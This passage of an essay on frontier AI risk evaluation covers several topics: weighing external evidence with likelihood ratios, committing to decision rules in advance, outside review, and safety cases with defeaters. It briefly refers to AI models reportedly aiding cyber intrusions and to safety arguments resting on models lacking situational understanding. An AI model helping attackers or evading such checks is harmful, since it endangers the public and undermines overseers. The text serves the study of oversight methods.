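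The worry is justified if a developer overrides tests without saying what would end the override. But the same cut-off can justify removing safeguards as well as imposing them. If M passed the weaker but independent second test described earlier, its chance of being dangerous would fall to about 4%, and the developer could remove the safeguards. The developer should schedule that test when it imposes them. Companies can also loosen their standards over time, as Anthropic arguably did when it moved the warning level for its virology trial further from its models' results. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often apply their capability thresholds without a safety margin, although the EU Code requires one.

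Another objection is that outside warnings may be hype or lobbying. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and a developer may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The likelihood ratio can account for this. Suppose a security firm would announce a wave of AI-driven attacks 80% of the time if there were one and 60% of the time if there weren't. Its announcement is only 1.33 times as likely if the attacks are real as if they aren't. An investigator with nothing to sell, who would also report a real wave 80% of the time but raise a false alarm only 10% of the time, provides a ratio of 8. An admission that embarrasses its source, such as OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, is usually more credible than a warning that helps to sell something. Developers should judge their own reassuring tests by the same standard, since they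 also have products to sell.

Self-serving selection is the most difficult of these problems. If M's developer counted the old trial that found no uplift but left out the two intrusions, the estimated chance that M is dangerous after its pass would fall from 8% to 4%, below the cut-off, even though every statement in the report was true. Barrett and colleagues describe such motivated reasoning as a normal risk for anyone who builds the case for their own product. A team that expects its model to be safe may, without noticing, pick test tasks that are less likely to reveal a dangerous ability. Allowing external evidence gives such a team more material to choose from, but ignoring it would be worse because the developer could then rely on a single test that it designed itself.

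### Deciding before the score arrives

Developers have less room to choose convenient evidence if they commit to a method before they see the result. They could record the external evidence, the weight they give each item, the test's estimated miss rate, the relative costs and the action that each result would trigger. M's developer could have written this in advance:

| Test result | If the intrusion reports hold up | If the reports turn out to be irrelevant |
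|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8% chance of danger: add safeguards | 4%: release as it is |
| Fail | 87%: add safeguards or hold back | 77%: add safeguards or hold back |

The table shows that the reports affect the decision only if M passes. If M fails, the developer should act regardless of what investigators conclude about the reports.

Risk limits set in advance stop a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that they also tempt the company to lower its risk estimates, because everyone can see which estimate will permit a release. The paper suggests that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in more outside assessors and have each one assess only one step. For biological weapons, for example, different people could estimate how much AI helps with obtaining a pathogen, producing it in quantity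 and releasing it.

The weights a developer has written down for its evidence can become outdated before the test ends. If a serious attack occurs before then, the developer should change the weights, but keep the originals and record why it changed them. The developer may also lack important facts. Companies know most about what their models can do, but governments have intelligence about possible attackers and society's weak points, so neither can judge the weights well alone.

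Developers should also state what would reverse a decision to release a model. The EU Code requires this, but companies don't always do it well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% for its evidence that its safeguards were strong enough, partly because the policy listed "potential" checks without specifying what result would be sufficient.

The reviewers of DeepMind's argument similarly complain that developers deliberately improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on, because a model that understands its situation is more useful. Developers should therefore describe the behaviour that would make the argument invalid and justify how long it remains valid. M's developer could commit to reconsidering after three months, or sooner if investigators find that the rival gave the intruders decisive help or if better tools raise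 M's score above the threshold.

Outside reviewers can look for evidence that a developer left out. Barrett and colleagues propose three rounds of challenge: by the team that wrote the argument, by experts elsewhere in the company, and by outsiders whose explicit goal is to find mistakes. They compare this with a trial, where the defence and the prosecution are both biased but arguing against each other tends to produce an accurate verdict. They also cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

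The comparison with a trial works only if both sides can see the evidence. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's argument had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had relied on the argument when it released Gemini. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four months of work combined. A company that releases models every few weeks could not wait three months each time. Reviewers could instead examine the reusable parts of the reasoning, such as the assumptions about attackers, between releases and check only new results before each release.

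Reviewers also need to be independent of the company. Ziosi and colleagues list several proposals, including pooled or public funding, a regulator's list of auditors who would take turns, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Few organisations have the expertise and computing power for this work, so the list might be short.

### Safety cases that answer doubts

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For M, one claim might be that the test would have detected the dangerous ability, and another that no attacker has better tools than the testers did. A good safety case also lists "defeaters", doubts that could undermine part of the argument, and either answers each one or marks it as unresolved. The two intrusions would be a defeater in M's safety case.

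Barrett and colleagues applied this method to part of an argument that an AI system could not help cyberattackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole. With 95% confidence in each, the developer could be only 70% confident in the whole. The researchers doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on questions that depend on future events, and a full safety case would have many more components.

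External evidence can strengthen the case for a claim that a test already supports. If a test makes a developer 90% sure of a claim, and outside evidence would make it 90% sure without the test, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, provided they fail independently. External evidence that contradicts the test can reduce confidence in the whole argument, however strong its other parts are.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI researchers' versions of safety cases have significant limitations, and draws lessons from established safety engineering. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out risks nobody has thought of, so it may give a false sense of safety. The people who reviewed DeepMind's argument tried a formal method for measuring how strongly each test result supported its claim. They found that the exercise improved their thinking but that its results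 weren't directly useful, which is a reason for caution about assigning exact weights to evidence.

AI can now also write a polished safety case that nobody at the company fully understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person who approves a release sign a statement that they understand the argument well enough to decide, listing what they don't understand and whether it matters. The company would also check the argument for "external coherence" by comparing it with outside sources and explaining any disagreement. Besides reporting that M passed, its developer would have to explain why a rival with similar scores appears in two intrusion reports, for example by showing that M fails at the steps the rival performed.

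This check seems the most direct remedy for selective evidence, because it makes the developer explain the findings that don't fit. But the developer still decides which outside sources to compare, and a source that agrees with the developer may share its mistake. The researchers tried their method on an invented robotics company and on a published argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They considered the check one of the two most valuable additions to existing practice. They have not yet tried their tests of whether a decision-maker understands the argument. Stephen Barrett also worked on the 2025 confidence study and led the review of DeepMind's argument. The three papers broadly agree on the value of safety cases and outside challenge, but because of this overlap their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three unconnected studies.
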